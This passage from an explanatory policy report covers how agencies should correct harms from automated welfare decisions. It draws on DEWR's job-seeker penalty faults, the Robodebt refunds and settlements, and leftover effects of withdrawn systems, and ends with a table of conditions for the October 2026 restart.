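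3. Recalculate from evidence. Use payslips, payroll records or the facts of the missed appointment, and have someone outside the original team check a sample. If the evidence is gone because the agency took too long, decide in the person's favour.
4. Refund the money. Send a letter with the original decision, the new calculation and the amount, and offer help with claims for other losses.
5. Correct copied records. Remove the false debt or penalty from risk scores, training data, debt collectors' lists and any later decision that relied on it.
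6. Rebuild staff skill. Have officers practise on old cases before they decide new ones, because people lose skills that software has been using for them.

A fault in DEWR's software shows why the fifth step needs separate testing. When officials removed a demerit, the software sometimes left the person in the Penalty Zone that the demerit had helped put them in. This affected 73 people and produced 99 wrong penalties. The fault came from an earlier repair to the same system. Correcting a record or a piece of code can therefore leave the effects of the original error in place or create new errors.

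The sixth step is easy to underestimate. From 2018 to 2024, officers recorded whether someone had an excuse and the software handled the remaining steps. When persistent-failure cancellations return, officers will have to decide whether losing four weeks' income is a suitable response, and adding a box to their screen won't teach them how to do that.

### Paying automatically or inviting claims

An agency can provide automatic redress, where it works out from its own records whom it owes and pays them, or invite claims, where people have to apply. DEWR combined the two for the 964 people, reviewing their cases without an application but requiring claims for further losses. It chose invited claims for the much larger group who lost payments under the reconnection rule. It is using its data to identify those most likely to qualify, and began inviting them in batches in October 2026. Anyone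 can apply without an invitation, and an invitation doesn't guarantee payment.

Automatic payment reaches people who have moved, lost their documents or had enough of dealing with the agency. Its main drawback is that it also pays some people who would have lost the money even under a lawful decision. DEWR, for example, recommended an average of about A$1,440 for each of the 651 people it chose to compensate. Paying the other 313 the same would have added about A$450,000, or about A$470 for each of the 964 cases. If deciding who deserved compensation cost more than that per case, it would have been cheaper to pay everyone.

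This calculation doesn't apply as well to 310,000 people. Paying each of them the same amount would cost about A$446 million, and some may have stopped responding because they had found work and no longer needed benefits. For the 964, DEWR also argued that its compensation scheme requires it to consider each person's loss individually.

An agency can combine the two methods. It could automatically pay a basic amount to anyone who reapplied within a month of a wrongful cancellation, since they probably still needed the benefit. It could then invite claims from everyone else and let people with larger losses claim the difference. Similarly, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that DEWR and Services Australia plan for errors, with options for correcting them on a large scale instead of only case by case.

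### What late correction cost in Robodebt

The Robodebt refunds were much larger, at A$746 million for about 381,000 people. The government had collected this money unlawfully, so returning it was the minimum it owed them. Two class-action settlements added compensation.

The Federal Court approved the first settlement, worth A$112 million, in June 2021. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. It also agreed to pay up to A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million in legal costs. The second settlement also needed the court's approval, so victims may not have received the agreed amount.

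Adding both settlements to the A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts gives about A$2.41 billion, which matches Carney's total of A$2.4 billion. This match supports the earlier reading that the A$1.751 billion already includes the refunds.

Compensation across the two settlements totals A$587 million, or 79 cents for every dollar refunded. Stopping earlier would have reduced both amounts, because fewer people would have paid and officials would have had less to conceal. The second settlement came almost six years after the government stopped relying on averaging. People had spent years believing they owed the money, which compensation cannot undo.

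### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

"AI debris" is a term from June 2026 for the risk that remains after an organisation withdraws a failed system. Old scores, letters, instructions and habits can keep affecting people after the software is switched off.

The Dutch benefits agency kept using its risk model's last scores for months after it stopped running the model. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning job seekers that their next failure could lead to cancellation, although DEWR had paused those cancellations seven months earlier. DEWR's guidelines for providers apparently didn't mention the pause until June 2025. The letters may have frightened people into complying to avoid a penalty that had been paused.

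These cases show that what a withdrawn system leaves behind can cause harm, but not how often it does or how long the harm usually lasts. They also don't show that AI leaves more behind than ordinary software. The Dutch model learned from data, but the job seekers' system and Robodebt applied fixed rules. An agency should therefore check for remnants after withdrawing any automated system. It can start by listing everywhere the system sent its results and every document that describes to staff or the public how it works.

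### Conditions for a restart

An agency should meet these conditions before it switches a suspended system back on. The second column compares them with what DEWR and its critics have said about the October 2026 restart:

| Condition | October 2026 restart |
|---|---|
| An outside lawyer has matched each legal requirement to a step in the process | DEWR had a legal review, but The Antipoverty Centre and other groups say legal questions remain |
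| The software gives the right answer on old cases, including those it got wrong | DEWR corrected the dates and made the restart depend on successful testing |
| Someone who doesn't run the system approves the restart | The Secretary, who is responsible for the system, made the decision |
| Staff can handle the extra calls and reviews | Advocacy groups report waits of more than three hours |
| Letters and staff instructions match the current rules | DEWR updated its notices and supported providers with training |
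| People harmed earlier have received money or an offer of help | Invitations to claim began in the month of the restart |
| Every safeguard that the law requires is in force | The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft |

The restart is strongest on the software and the letters, and its weakest points are outside approval, phone capacity and the missing framework. These weaknesses do not show that the new cancellations are unlawful, but if they are, delays in answering calls could again keep people from correcting them in time.

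DEWR restarted the high-volume reconnection rule before the much rarer cancellations for persistent failures. This order is defensible because the date fault was easier to fix than the missing discretion, but it also means that a remaining fault could affect many people quickly.

An agency can reduce that risk by starting with a small random group and having a person check each cancellation before it takes effect. As in testing before launch, 300 decisions without an error would be a reasonable first target. At the old rate of more than 80,000 cancellations a year, DEWR would reach 300 in about one working day.
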